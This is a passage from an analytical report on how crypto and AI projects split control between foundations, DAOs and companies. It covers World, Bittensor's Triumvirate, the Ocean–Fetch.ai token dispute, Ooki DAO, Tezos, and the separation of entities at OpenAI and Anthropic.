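But the directors are the first to decide whether the exception applies. Suppose the DAO votes to replace Tools for Humanity as the manufacturer of Orbs. Directors who believed this would stop production for a year could argue that it would harm the Foundation and that their duties forbade it. They might be sincere, but directors chosen by the founders would probably find the argument more convincing than directors elected by users.

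Someone then has to be able to challenge the refusal. The law firm Ogier, World Foundation's outside counsel, explains that a foundation company's supervisor can make sure the directors meet their obligations to the DAO. This works only if the supervisor is independent of the founders, and World Foundation's public description does not name a supervisor. Voters would depend on the supervisor unless the constitution gives them the right to sue.

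World's DAO appears to have held no binding vote by December 2026, more than three years after the token launched. The early white paper promised that a process for improvement proposals would open "soon", but did not specify how power would be divided between token holders and World ID holders. This promise shows that the Foundation planned for a handover, but the Foundation has not yet transferred any decisions in practice.

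Who gets to vote could determine whether the company's backers keep control. If Tools for Humanity, its investors and its initial team kept their quarter of the original WLD and each token carried one vote, they could outvote the community unless holders of more than a third of the community's tokens took part. Turnout that high would be unusual, and according to the white paper, people often fail to engage with governance votes.

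World could instead give every World ID holder one vote, which the white paper presents as a more democratic option. This would stop large investors from buying influence directly. But people get the strongest form of World ID from an Orb, so whoever approves, makes and places the Orbs would influence who could vote. For an election to be fair, outsiders would need to check that each Orb registered real people and that no region was left out for political reasons.

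### Who can change Bittensor?

Bittensor, a blockchain network for developing AI, is a clearer example of a handover that its founders have announced but not completed. It consists of subnets, smaller markets that each pay participants for a particular task, such as training a model. The network regularly creates new tokens, known as emissions, and divides them among the subnets. TAO is the main token, and each subnet also has its own, called alpha. The Opentensor Foundation has developed and managed the network.

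Three of the Foundation's keys control "sudo", the command for upgrading the software and changing the network's rules, according to Bittensor's official documentation. The three keyholders are called the Triumvirate. The Foundation appointed all of them, and any two can use the command, according to Bittensor's developer guide.

Large token holders seem to have had greater formal power two years ago. Bittensor's documentation from December 2024 describes a Senate of the network's leading delegates, who represent other token holders. More than half of the Senate had to approve the Triumvirate's proposals. The developers have since removed the Senate from the software, and there is now no voting on the blockchain.

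They have designed a replacement, which Bittensor's *Governance Plan* sets out in stages:

1. One of up to 20 approved proposers submits a change.
2. At least two of the Triumvirate's three members approve it within seven days, or it fails.
3. Up to 32 reviewers then have between one and two days to object. Sixteen seats go to leading subnet owners and 16 to large stakeholders, and the membership changes every 60 days.
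4. The change takes effect unless at least 51% of the reviewers vote against it. If 75% vote in favour, it takes effect immediately.

If all 32 seats belonged to different people and the percentages applied to the whole group, it would take 17 votes to stop a change and 24 to speed it up. If nobody voted, the change would go through.

This would limit the Triumvirate's power, but only modestly. Subnet owners and stakeholders could block a change but not force one through, because the Triumvirate would still have to approve everything. The choice of proposers also matters. *Church of Rao Calls for Broader Community Input*, an article on the Bittensor news site The TAO Daily, reported that the Opentensor Foundation would control most of the proposers under an early version of the plan. The official documentation now describes proposers as community members, but they and the Triumvirate members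 would still be appointed, not elected.

The stated launch dates for Bittensor's governance system have been unreliable. In May 2026, co-founder Jacob Steeves said the system would arrive that summer, according to The TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor's Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet*. A preview of Bittensor's documentation, last edited on 19 June, described the system as "live as of June 24th, 2026". But in August, the governance plan still carried a warning that the system was not running on the main network.

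Bittensor's *Releases* lists at least 12 upgrades between July and October 2026, and neither these nor the upcoming ones include the new governance system. If the documentation is right that upgrades go through sudo, the Triumvirate approved all of them. Anyone who relied on the June preview would have thought the Triumvirate could no longer approve upgrades alone.

### What has the Opentensor Foundation transferred?

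The most visible changes are in the Foundation's leadership and the code repositories, where developers store and edit the software. Steeves stepped down as the Foundation's chief executive in February 2026, The TAO Daily reported. The repositories passed to a group called Latent 11 in April, according to *Bittensor's Two-Front Governance Crisis* (2026), a blog post by the blockchain infrastructure company BlockEden.xyz.

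Bittensor's own documentation contradicts BlockEden.xyz's conclusion that no central entity could override the network's decisions any more. Whoever controls a repository can decide what goes into the next version of the code, but the holders of the sudo keys decide whether the network runs it. Transferring the repositories without the keys therefore does not transfer the most important power.

GitHub now hosts Bittensor's blockchain code under an organisation called RaoFoundation, which shows no public members. Anyone can read the code, but outsiders cannot see from the organisation's page who has permission to approve changes.

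Some narrower powers have moved to participants. Since July, someone who locks up enough of a subnet's tokens has been able to take over its ownership. Since October, subnet owners have been able to choose, within limits, how to split emissions between themselves, the validators who check work and the miners who do it. The Triumvirate could presumably reverse these changes with another upgrade.

Steeves also plans to dissolve the Opentensor Foundation, whose teams have been moving into separate companies. Dissolving it would not in itself disperse control. If the three keyholders kept their keys and the new system was still not running, they would have the same power as before, and there would no longer be a foundation that could replace them.

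### Covenant AI's departure

The dispute over control of Bittensor became public on 9 April 2026, when Covenant AI, which ran three Bittensor subnets, announced that it was leaving. The company had trained Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter language model, on computers belonging to more than 70 independent contributors. Unchained, a crypto news site, called this the largest decentralized training run of its kind. Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, said the company could no longer build on a network whose governance contradicted its promises, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026).

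Dare accused Steeves of controlling the Triumvirate in practice and using his position to punish Covenant AI. He alleged that Steeves had suspended emissions to the company's subnets, taken away its power to moderate its chat channels, shut down its infrastructure and sold tokens to put financial pressure on it. TAO's price fell from $338 to $285 within two hours of the announcement.

Steeves replied the next day, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He said he could not suspend emissions and had no privileges beyond those of any TAO holder. He said he had sold some of his alpha because the subnets were not running, and that this affected their emissions just as anyone else's trades would. He put the sales at less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams.

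Steeves acknowledged that he had temporarily stopped Dare from deleting posts in a channel, but said Dare had been removing honest criticism and had kept his role as moderator. He said he didn't know what the claim about infrastructure meant.

Blockchain records should make it possible to check the accusation about emissions. They should include a sudo command if someone used one to cut Covenant AI's emissions, or the alpha sales and the network's automatic response if the cut came only from falling alpha prices. Steeves's explanation is plausible, especially since one keyholder cannot use sudo alone, but his denial and Dare's statement cannot replace those records.

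Dare's broader complaint has better support, because the documentation confirms that the Foundation's appointees still hold the keys and that token holders have no vote. This does not prove that Steeves personally directs the keyholders, but he did not respond to that claim or to the charge that the network's governance was a facade.

After the exit, Steeves proposed letting subnet owners lock their tokens for a set period to show others how committed they were. He said Dare had worked on the idea before leaving the Opentensor Foundation, according to Index.vn. Locking tokens could reassure investors that a subnet's owner won't suddenly sell and leave, but it wouldn't reassure an owner worried about the Triumvirate.

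### Does a handover put software beyond the law?

Founders can also hand over control to avoid responsibility, as the CFTC alleged in its case against Ooki DAO. The case tested what happens when a group of token holders takes over a business that was already breaking the law.

The company bZeroX ran the bZx Protocol, software that let people borrow money to bet on cryptocurrency prices. bZeroX held administrator keys that let it change the code, pause trading and move customers' funds. In August 2021 it transferred control to a DAO, later named Ooki DAO. The CFTC alleged that the founders believed the transfer would protect the protocol from regulators. The DAO kept offering the same trades and collecting fees.

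The CFTC settled with bZeroX and its two founders in September 2022 and sued the DAO at the same time. Groups including the investment firms Paradigm and a16z argued that the DAO should not be treated as an association that the CFTC could sue. They also argued that the law was not meant to restrict token holders' votes, since the votes did not themselves place trades.

Judge William Orrick of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected these arguments in his *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023). He held that the DAO was an unincorporated association, and therefore a "person" that could break the Commodity Exchange Act. Its token holders controlled the protocol through its keys. He found three violations: illegal trading, acting as a broker without registering, and failing to carry out the required checks on customers.

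The handover helped to justify a permanent injunction against the DAO. Orrick noted that the company had transferred the business "apparently for the express purpose of avoiding regulation", and he treated this as a sign that the violations would continue. He also imposed a penalty of $643,542 and ordered the website to be taken down.

The ruling was a default judgment, and Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* notes that such judgments have limited power to bind later courts. Nobody appeared to defend the DAO, so the judge had to assume that the CFTC's factual allegations were true. Anyone who had come forward would have risked identifying themselves as a member.

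The CFTC won the case, but the law firm Kramer Levin pointed out that the agency might struggle to find anyone to pay the penalty, because it had already settled with the founders, the most obvious targets. The DAO's structure did not protect it from liability, but it may have protected individual token holders by making them hard to find.

For AI developers, the case suggests that a real transfer of control can make the new controllers legally responsible without making the activity lawful. Token holders who vote on an AI marketplace's software could be taking on more risk than they realise, particularly if no foundation or other legal entity shields them from claims.

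### The risk of handing over too early

A company that keeps every key can abuse its power, but if it gives them all up too soon, there may be nobody to repair a serious fault. World's early white paper makes this argument for moving slowly, warning that broad and inclusive voting can be slow and expensive, and that transferring control without a tested plan is "a failure mode to be avoided". The risk is real, but the argument also benefits World because it justifies leaving the Foundation's board in charge.

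Suppose a network of AI agents has a flaw that lets attackers read customers' passwords. If the developer holds the upgrade keys, it might fix the flaw in an hour. If token holders need seven days to vote, attackers have a week to exploit the flaw, and more of them could learn where to look from the published proposal. If nobody can change the software, the only remedy may be to persuade customers to stop using it.

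Even a small group of signers can be slow to approve a change. Arbitrum's *BoLD upgrade playbook for multisig and security council chains*, a technical guide for blockchain operators, is meant for upgrades where collecting signatures takes days. Adding signers makes it harder for one company to seize control, but also makes it more likely that someone will be asleep, travelling or unwilling to sign during an emergency.

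Two Bittensor upgrades in August 2026 show why a fast correction can be useful. The first changed how the network decides whether someone has locked enough tokens to take over a subnet. The next raised the cost of a takeover above its earlier level, which suggests that the first had made takeovers too cheap. Under the planned system, this correction would have needed the Triumvirate's approval and then waited at least a day, unless about 24 reviewers had quickly voted for it.

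One compromise is to separate the power to stop the software from the power to change it. At Lido, any three of five designated signers can pause certain transfers between blockchains in an emergency. A similar group could pause a dangerous AI service within minutes while a wider vote decided how to repair it. The founders' company could hold one or two of the five signing keys, so its engineers could call for a pause but not impose one alone.

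A pause can also do harm, for example if customers rely on the service for medical advice or cannot withdraw their money. The rules could make each pause expire after, say, 72 hours unless token holders renewed it, and require the signers to publish their reasons. Ordinary upgrades could take effect only after a longer delay, so that users who objected would have time to leave.

How well these safeguards work depends on the AI product. A group with the right keys can pause an online service or a payment system, but it cannot recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded. For such a model, the decision to release the weights matters more than any later handover of control, because no board, company or vote can reverse the release.

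## What happened when the entities' interests collided?

Founders who lead several entities can leave it unclear which one owns a treasury without causing problems, as long as they agree. In October 2025, unclear ownership led to a dispute over more than $100 million of tokens. Ocean Protocol, which runs a data exchange for AI developers, left the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance, which it had formed with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET the year before. Fetch.ai accuses Ocean of selling tokens that Ocean had promised to its community. Ocean says the tokens belonged to a separate entity that had made no promises to Fetch.ai.

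### One token, three treasuries

Before the merger, Fetch.ai's token was FET, SingularityNET's was AGIX and Ocean's was OCEAN. The projects planned to replace all three with a token called ASI, but FET just took the new name and most exchanges kept listing it as FET, according to The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET*. Holders of AGIX and OCEAN could swap them for FET at fixed rates, with one OCEAN worth 0.433226 FET.

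The swap was voluntary, so some OCEAN kept trading and Ocean later had a token to return to. In April 2024, Mayer Brown had expected the swap to be compulsory and the old tokens to be worthless until converted.

The projects approved the merger in different ways. Fetch.ai's token holders voted three times and SingularityNET's vote required a supermajority, but Ocean joined without asking its token holders. A council was to guide the Alliance, with Fetch.ai's founder, Humayun Sheikh, as chairman and SingularityNET's Ben Goertzel as chief executive. Ocean's co-founders, Bruce Pon and Trent McConaghy, took the other two places. Admitting a new project, issuing more tokens or changing the council's constitution required the approval of two-thirds of the council and a majority of token votes, followed by ratification by each of the three foundations.

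Mayer Brown's examples of decisions that needed a vote don't include a project selling tokens it already held. The three projects now shared one token price but kept separate treasuries. A project that sold a large block of FET would keep all the proceeds, but any fall in the price would hurt everyone who held FET. Mayer Brown also warned that the council members owed no fiduciary duties to token holders.

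### Who owned Ocean's community tokens?

The dispute involves three entities on Ocean's side and two on the other.

| Entity | What it is | Its part in the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Ocean Protocol Foundation Ltd | The foundation that oversees Ocean's technology | Joined the Alliance in 2024 and left in 2025 |
| OceanDAO | A DAO associated with Ocean | Held the community tokens, according to Ocean |
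| Ocean Expeditions Ltd | A Cayman Islands entity formed in June 2025 | Received OceanDAO's assets and allegedly sold most of them |
| Superintelligence Alliance Ltd | The Alliance's joint entity | Accused Ocean of an apparent breach of contract |
| Fetch Compute, Inc. | A Fetch.ai company | Is suing the three Ocean entities and three individuals |

In May 2023, Ocean announced that it had created 719.1 million OCEAN, 51% of the total supply, in a multisignature wallet "for community incentives". It sent another 77.8 million to a wallet belonging to OceanDAO. In April 2024, the three projects wrote in their joint vision paper that around 700 million OCEAN were designed for community incentives and would still be used for that after the merger. *To the ASI & Ocean Communities*, an open note from Superintelligence Alliance in its dispute with Ocean, quotes both documents.

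According to the note, Ocean now says that OceanDAO is separate from the Ocean Protocol Foundation and "not controlled" by it. Ocean also says that the OceanDAO collective set up Ocean Expeditions in June 2025 and moved its assets there. Pon is the sole director of Ocean Expeditions and one of several people who hold keys to its wallet.

Its legal form is less clear. The complaint names a limited company, but *Ocean Protocol Denies Token Theft Allegations as ASI Alliance Rift Deepens* (Okoth, 2025) calls it a legal trust. Both could be right, since a company can act as a trustee. The difference matters to the community because an ordinary company could pay the money to its own shareholders, but a trustee could not. The Alliance has asked Ocean to publish the shareholder register and say who ultimately benefits.

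### The conversion and the alleged sales

Fetch Compute and three token holders sued on 4 November 2025. Their complaint, as summarised in CryptoSlate's *Crypto’s flagship AI project fractures*, alleges this sequence of events:

1. Ocean's founders created Ocean Expeditions on 27 June 2025 and moved OceanDAO's assets into it by 30 June.
2. From about 1 July, they converted 661,218,319 OCEAN into 286,456,967.46 FET.
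3. They then sold about 263 million FET.
4. The Ocean Protocol Foundation left the Alliance on 8–9 October.

The second step matches the Alliance's fixed rate:

661,218,319 OCEAN × 0.433226 = about 286,457,000 FET

The plaintiffs object to who converted the tokens and what happened to the FET afterwards, not to the rate Ocean got. If the alleged sales figure is right, Ocean's side sold about 92% of the FET it received, equal to more than 10% of all FET in circulation.

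Ocean does not dispute the conversion, which its own account dates to 1 July. The sales are harder to establish. Bubblemaps, a firm that traces blockchain payments, found that nearly 270 million FET, worth $120 million, had gone to the exchange Binance or to a private dealer by 14 October, Unchained reported. This is good evidence that the tokens moved, but an owner can deposit tokens at an exchange without selling them, and the blockchain doesn't record what happens inside the exchange.

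According to the Alliance's note, Ocean gives a much lower figure, saying that Ocean Expeditions raised about $22.4 million for the Ocean community. At about $0.44 per FET, the average price implied by Bubblemaps' figures, selling only about 50 million tokens would raise that much. Ocean Expeditions might have kept or swapped the rest, sold them at much lower prices, or left some proceeds out of its figure. Records from Binance and the dealer could show what happened.

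The harm to other FET holders is also uncertain. The plaintiffs allege that the sales depressed FET's price and used up a reserve meant to pay contributors for years. The Block reported that FET fell only about 3.8% on the news of Ocean's exit, but most of the alleged sales had taken place by then and could already have lowered the price. The whole crypto market crashed the next day, so Ocean's effect on later prices is very hard to isolate.

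### Ocean's exit and countercharges

The Ocean Protocol Foundation withdrew its directors from the Alliance and resigned as a member on 9 October. The Block reported that the foundation wanted its own funding and control over its token's economics. Forkast reported that Ocean publicly blamed pressure from Fetch.ai over converting tokens.

The Superintelligence Alliance first responded that "transitions are natural". Its board then said in a statement that Ocean had apparently broken its contracts with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET, and announced that it would suspend the bridge, the software that converted OCEAN into FET.

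Suspending the bridge mainly affected people who had not yet converted their tokens. About 270 million OCEAN remained unconverted, held at more than 37,000 blockchain addresses. Converting all of it would take about 117 million FET. Okoth reported Ocean's main countercharge, that the Token Merger Agreement still required Fetch.ai to put 110.9 million FET into the bridge. That would be enough to convert about 256 million OCEAN, nearly all of the remaining tokens.

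The Alliance's board was meanwhile taking advice on whether its community could decide what to do with about 110 million unconverted FET, including destroying them. Destroying them would have made the remaining FET scarcer, but OCEAN holders would have lost the tokens meant for their conversion. Each side accused the other of keeping tokens promised to ordinary holders.

Ocean called Sheikh's accusations "false, misleading, and libelous". It argued that neither OceanDAO nor Ocean Expeditions owed the Alliance anything because neither had signed the merger agreement. Sheikh, Fetch.ai's chief executive, offered $250,000 to anyone who could identify the people who controlled OceanDAO's wallet. The offer shows that he knew little about who controlled a large share of his token's supply more than a year after the merger.

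A settlement briefly seemed likely. On 24 October, the news site Cointelegraph posted that Ocean would return about $120 million in FET, according to posts compiled by Bubblemaps (2025). Three days later, Ocean again said that the community tokens belonged to Ocean Expeditions, and Fetch Compute sued the following week.

### The lawsuit in New York

The defendants are the three Ocean entities, Pon, McConaghy and Christina Pon. The plaintiffs, who want to represent a class of token holders, allege fraud, conspiracy, breach of contract and violations of New York business law, among other claims. They seek damages and want the court to undo transactions and make the defendants give up their gains. CryptoSlate does not list SingularityNET among the plaintiffs. Goertzel said he had been "very unpleasantly surprised" by some of Ocean's actions but preferred to leave legal matters to the lawyers.

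Preston Byrne, a lawyer for the Ocean Protocol Foundation, called the case "a very strange lawsuit" that seemed designed for social media. According to Law360's *Fetch Compute, Inc. et al v. Pon et al*, the founders and the DAO objected in February 2026 that the New York court has no jurisdiction over them because the individual defendants live in Romania and Germany and the organization is decentralized. Judge Dale Ho has the case. Law360's coverage ends with that objection, and no ruling on it, dismissal or settlement appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

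### Were the Ocean entities really separate?

Ocean's use of separate entities could affect the case before the court considers the token sales. A US court can hear claims against a foreign defendant only if that defendant has a sufficient connection to the place where the court sits. The plaintiffs have to show this connection for each entity, unless the founders ran them as a single operation. In that case, the plaintiffs can argue that one entity's dealings in New York count against the others.

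If the case goes ahead, the contract claim will depend heavily on who signed the merger agreement, because a contract normally binds only its parties. To hold Ocean Expeditions to the agreement, the plaintiffs would probably have to show that the Foundation signed on OceanDAO's behalf, or controlled OceanDAO so completely that the court should treat the two as one entity.

In its open note, the Alliance asks for evidence that would help decide this: what OceanDAO has voted on since it stopped awarding grants, who chose the people with the wallet keys, and whether any vote approved the conversion and sales. Ocean's defence would be strong if OCEAN holders voted for the conversion and independent key holders carried it out. It would be weaker if a few people close to the Foundation moved 661 million tokens without asking anyone, because OceanDAO would then seem to be little more than a name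 for a wallet.

Pon's two roles are relevant but would not prove the plaintiffs' case. One person may lawfully direct several entities, and courts usually look for more, such as mixed funds, missing records or using one entity to commit fraud through another. The transfer to a new Cayman entity days before the conversion looks suspicious, but it could be innocent, because DAOs commonly adopt a legal entity to protect members from personal liability.

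Proving that the entities were separate might not clear the Foundation of fraud. The plaintiffs allege that the promises about community tokens were central to the votes that approved the merger. If the Foundation had no control over those tokens, it was making promises about someone else's property. But the plaintiffs must show that the statements were false or misleading when Ocean made them, since a sincere plan that changed a year later is not normally fraud. They also claim promissory estoppel, which can make a promise enforceable without a contract if people reasonably relied on it.

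To collect money held by Ocean Expeditions, the plaintiffs would need either a judgment against both it and the Foundation or a court order treating the two as one entity. They might then have to enforce that ruling in the Cayman Islands.

### Tezos: the money and the code in different hands

Ocean's critics say its entities were too closely connected. Eight years earlier, the blockchain project Tezos had problems because its foundation was independent enough to defy the project's founders.

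Tezos raised about $232 million from the public in July 2017. The money went to the Tezos Foundation in Switzerland, led by Johann Gevers. The code belonged to Dynamic Ledger Solutions, a Delaware company controlled by the project's founders, Arthur and Kathleen Breitman. The foundation was due to buy the company once the network had run successfully for three months. In return, the company's shareholders would get 8.5% of the money raised, or about $20 million, and 10% of the tokens.

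The founders could not be paid until the foundation funded the launch, and the foundation needed their code to give buyers anything for their money. In October 2017, Reuters reported that the Breitmans were trying to remove Gevers, whom they accused of self-dealing. Gevers denied it and accused them of trying to take control of the foundation. A Swiss foundation has no shareholders, so the Breitmans could not vote Gevers out. Gevers could not easily replace the people who understood the code.

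The deadlock lasted until February 2018, when Gevers and another board member left. Ryan Jesperson became president. He was a Tezos supporter who had helped organise a rival foundation that could have launched the network without the original one. The threat of being bypassed may have forced the change in leadership, which the founders' legal position did not allow them to force themselves. OpenAI's employees similarly reversed a board decision in 2023 by threatening to leave. A first version of the Tezos network went live in June 2018, and buyers who had sued over the token sale received a $25 million settlement in 2020.

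The Tezos Foundation's independence protected the money from the founders, which was one reason for having a foundation. But the two sides had no agreed way to resolve a dispute quickly. A contract could have named an arbitrator, or allowed a neutral party to release money for the launch while the dispute continued.

### Who gets paid when the operating company is sold?

The Ocean and Tezos disputes were between people who ran different entities. Token holders and shareholders can conflict even if everyone in charge gets along and follows the rules. Snipes, in *The Coin-To-Company Model*, traces this conflict to projects that pair an offshore foundation with a US development company. Token holders expect the project's success to raise the value of their tokens, while the company's managers have legal duties to its shareholders.

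The conflict is clearest when someone buys the company. For example, an AI developer might sell for $200 million and owe creditors $20 million, leaving $180 million for shareholders. Its founders and employees own 70% of the shares, and its investors own 30%. The project also has a billion tokens, worth $0.10 each before the sale. The buyer wants the engineers for another product, so the token's price halves.

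| Group | Tokens held | Paid from the sale | Change in value of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creditors | None | $20 million | None |
| Founders and employees | 100 million | $126 million | −$5 million |
| The company's investors | 200 million | $54 million | −$10 million |
| The foundation | 200 million | Nothing | −$10 million |
| The public | 500 million | Nothing | −$25 million |

The investors hold both kinds of asset, so the $54 million easily makes up for their loss on the tokens. The public owns half of the tokens and takes half of the loss, but gets none of the purchase price. A different buyer might invest in the network and raise the token's value, but the public would still depend on that buyer's plans.

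Directors who tried to protect token holders in a sale might have a legal problem. Under *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986), directors of a Delaware company being sold for cash generally have to seek the best price reasonably available to stockholders. They could not simply accept $160 million from a buyer who promised to look after the token. Directors of a public benefit corporation could consider token holders' losses, but token holders could not sue them for failing to do so.

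The foundation has more bargaining power if it owns something the company's buyer needs. For instance, if the company's licence to the core software ends when the company changes hands, the foundation can demand money or a promise of continued support before it grants a new licence. This is one reason to check who has power over intellectual property and suppliers before buying a token.

### Ocean's token and the sale of Interop Labs

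Ocean shows how token holders can lose their connection to an AI developer's success without any sale. OCEAN once had a role in payments, governance and rewards. Coin Bureau's *Ocean Protocol Review 2026* (2026) reports that, under Ocean's current documentation, the token is not intended for any of these uses. Data publishers can charge in other tokens, and Ocean pays its current rewards in USDC, a token pegged to the dollar. Ocean's network for renting out computing power had brought in only about $36,500 by late September 2026, and that income need not create any demand for OCEAN.

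When Ocean left the Alliance, it said it would use part of the profits from companies spun out of its technology to buy OCEAN and destroy it. If a spin-out made $10 million in profit and spent 10% of it this way, the $1 million in purchases might raise the price for remaining holders, but the spin-out's shareholders would own the company and the rest of the profit. OCEAN holders would have only a stated plan, with no fixed percentage. Coin Bureau notes that the large number of OCEAN already destroyed came mostly from conversions into FET, so it is not evidence that these purchases have happened.

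A sale outside AI closely resembles the worked example. In December 2025, the payments company Circle announced that it would acquire the team and proprietary technology of Interop Labs, the original developer of the Axelar blockchain network. The deal excluded the network, its foundation and its token, AXL, and another developer was to take over Interop Labs' work. Circle's money would therefore go to the owners of Interop Labs. AXL holders still had a working network with open-source code, but the token's price fell sharply after the announcement. Buyers of World's token, WLD, would be in a similar position if someone bought Tools for Humanity, because the token gave them no shares in the company.

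### Should everyone hold the same kind of claim?

One remedy is to issue a single class of claim, so that founders, investors and the public all hold the same asset. If the AI developer in the example had issued only tokens, each with an equal right to the sale price, the $180 million would come to $0.18 per token. The public would receive $90 million, the foundation $36 million, and the founders, employees and investors $54 million between them instead of the full $180 million. But founders and investors who expected this would have kept more tokens at the start. The public would benefit because nobody in charge would profit from moving value out of the token.

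However, a token with a right to the price paid for a business would probably be a security in the United States. A developer could instead issue only shares and sell ordinary prepaid credits for its AI service. This would remove the conflict, but the developer could no longer raise money from a freely traded token.

A less drastic approach is to keep the shares but send more revenue to the token. In November 2025, Uniswap Labs, the company behind the Uniswap trading protocol, and the Uniswap Foundation proposed that the company stop charging fees on its own app and that the protocol use its fees to destroy UNI tokens. Voters approved the proposal in December. The change reduces the everyday competition between shareholders and token holders over fees, but it does not by itself entitle UNI holders to a share of the sale price if someone buys Uniswap Labs.

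The foundation's licence could also entitle it to a share of the proceeds from any sale. In the worked example, a 20% payment would send $40 million to the foundation and leave $140 million for shareholders after debts. The foundation could use the money to hire new engineers for the network. If it promised to pass the money on to token holders, it would again face problems under securities law. The term would have to be in the licence before investors bought their shares, because they would be unlikely to give up 20% afterwards.

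### A route from tokens to shares

Snipes proposes a different solution, which keeps tokens and shares legally separate but gives some token holders a way to acquire both. A token holder first locks up tokens for a time to show commitment, and may pass identity and money-laundering checks. The holder can then ask the company for shares. If the company agrees, it sells or grants them under an existing exemption from US securities registration. For instance, wealthy investors could buy shares in a private placement, and people who had advised the company or contributed to its technology could receive them as payment.

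Someone who got shares this way would be paid like any other shareholder when the company is sold. If the company in the example had given 5% of its shares to committed token holders, they would have received $9 million. The model could also reward the users who had helped the product most, instead of whoever owned tokens on the day of the sale.

However, the token holder only gets a right to request shares. The company decides how many to offer and to whom. The shareholders who control it have a reason to offer few, since each new share reduces their own percentage.

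The voting rules have a similar weakness. Everyone who locks tokens can vote on the company's proposals, but only shareholders' votes are binding, and only the company knows which votes are theirs. If the holders of 80% of locked tokens voted against a sale and the company went ahead anyway, an outsider couldn't tell whether it had followed its own rules. An independent auditor could fix this by checking the count without making the shareholders' names public.

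Under this model, some value may even move from token holders to the company. Token holders belong to a DAO with no significant treasury, and any intellectual property they create for it passes to the DAO and then to the company without payment. Snipes argues that this avoids creating an expectation of profit, which helps keep the token outside securities law. But it also means a volunteer could improve an AI product, see the company sold for $200 million, and receive nothing unless the company had already agreed to give them shares.

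Snipes wrote the proposal for Molecule, a company that promotes the model and presented it to the SEC in March 2026. In November, SEC staff gave an assurance about Molecule's "LabsCo" that makes it easier for a company to sell tokens alongside shares, but does not require the company to let token holders become shareholders.

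## Is the separation only cosmetic?

In its lawsuit, Fetch.ai treats Ocean's entities as a single operation under several names, and critics of OpenAI and Bittensor have made similar charges. Critics who call a separation "illusory" or "theatre" can mean several things, each of which can be true without the others and needs different evidence. Some mean that the same people run every entity, or that the foundation relies on the company for money and knowledge. Others mean that nobody outside can enforce the foundation's purpose, that commercial pressure determines every hard decision, or that a few wallets hold most of the token votes.

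### Do the same people run every entity?

The complaint that the same people run the supposedly separate entities is the easiest to check, because directors' names are often public. It largely holds for OpenAI, where nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. It doesn't hold for Anthropic, whose trustees appoint other people as directors. World's foundation and operating company have no publicly known director in common, but the four directors of World's foundation also run the token issuer.

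Having different people in each entity is only limited evidence of separation, since employees can change employers and still follow the same people's plans. Critics got an example in January 2024, when about half of the 100 employees of Solana Labs, the company behind the Solana blockchain network, moved to a new company called Anza, which would maintain the software, as Ben Weiss reported in *Drama at Solana* (2024). Anza's executives said the move would help to decentralize the network. Critics in the crypto industry call such moves "decentralization theater" when they find them unconvincing.

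Anza was formed in Delaware on 20 June 2023, which looked bad because the SEC had alleged about two weeks earlier that Solana's token was an unregistered security. According to an unnamed source who spoke to Weiss, Jed Halfon, Anza's chief strategy officer, told employees that lawsuits were part of the reason. A Solana Labs spokesperson called the timing a coincidence, and Halfon said serious discussions had begun in the first half of 2022.

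A separation made for legal reasons can still be effective. Anza described itself as employee-owned. Solana Labs kept only 13% of it, and the co-founders Anatoly Yakovenko and Raj Gokal had no stake, so Labs probably could not outvote Anza's other owners. Anza's money came from a Solana Foundation grant, the size of which it would not disclose, so its engineers probably now depended on the Foundation instead of Labs. This change matters mainly if Labs and the Foundation disagree, which is unlikely if the same people run both.

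### Does the foundation depend on the company?

Gad Weiss, a legal scholar, thinks some dependence is almost unavoidable. In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2024), he argues that investors, founders and large technology companies have informal influence over an AI start-up regardless of its governing documents, because they supply its money, staff, data and computing power. OpenAI's board faced this kind of influence in 2023, when the company's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft.

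He also points out that people with no financial interest in a company have fewer reasons to ignore a danger, but usually know less about the product than the people who built it, so they may not notice the danger. A trustee who has never worked on AI might approve an unsafe model in good faith. Replacing insiders with outsiders can therefore reduce conflicts of interest but make decisions less informed, unless the outsiders have their own technical staff.

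Hiring those staff takes money that the company cannot withhold. Anthropic's trust has no such money. World's foundation raises its own by selling tokens, but their price depends on products that Tools for Humanity makes. The OpenAI Foundation is extremely rich, but most of its wealth is in OpenAI shares.

OpenAI could fix its version of the problem cheaply. If the Foundation sold 1% of a stake worth $190 billion, it would raise $1.9 billion. Spending 4% of that each year would provide $76 million for model testers, lawyers and safety researchers who did not work for the company. The sale would not affect the Foundation's Class N shares, and its services agreement already gives it a right to the models.

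### Can anyone outside enforce the purpose?

A PBC with no other entity above it is weak on this point. Michael Dorff, a law professor, describes benefit-corporation laws as "good reinforcement tools but not good enforcement tools". These laws can help directors who already want to pursue a mission, but do little to compel directors who don't. Joo agrees in *Can Entity Law Cure Corporate Social Irresponsibility?* (Joo, 2026), but is less optimistic than Dorff about what this implies about the laws.

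Many missions are also too vague for a court to apply. *AI Governance*, an essay from the venture capital firm Variant, cites the egg producer Vital Farms, whose stated public benefits include "bringing joy to our customers". A judge would probably struggle to rule on whether the company had met that goal, and "benefit humanity" is hardly more precise.

Nevada's attorney general can sue a benefit corporation that drifts from its mission, but Delaware's cannot, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices. The institute listed Elon Musk's xAI as a Nevada benefit corporation, but the 2026 survey of company law mentioned at the start treats it as an ordinary corporation, so the attorney general may no longer have this power over xAI.

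The separation has had a clear legal effect at OpenAI because it gives the attorneys general power over the charity. They used that power to win their safety conditions, and would not have had it if OpenAI had been a PBC alone.

The conditions may still cover the wrong things. Andrew Muchin Goldblatt, in an abstract posted by LexBlog, argues that OpenAI's structure creates real friction but "fires on the wrong triggers". The requirement to give California 21 days' notice is arguably an example, since it applies if OpenAI moves its headquarters out of the state but not if it releases a dangerous model.

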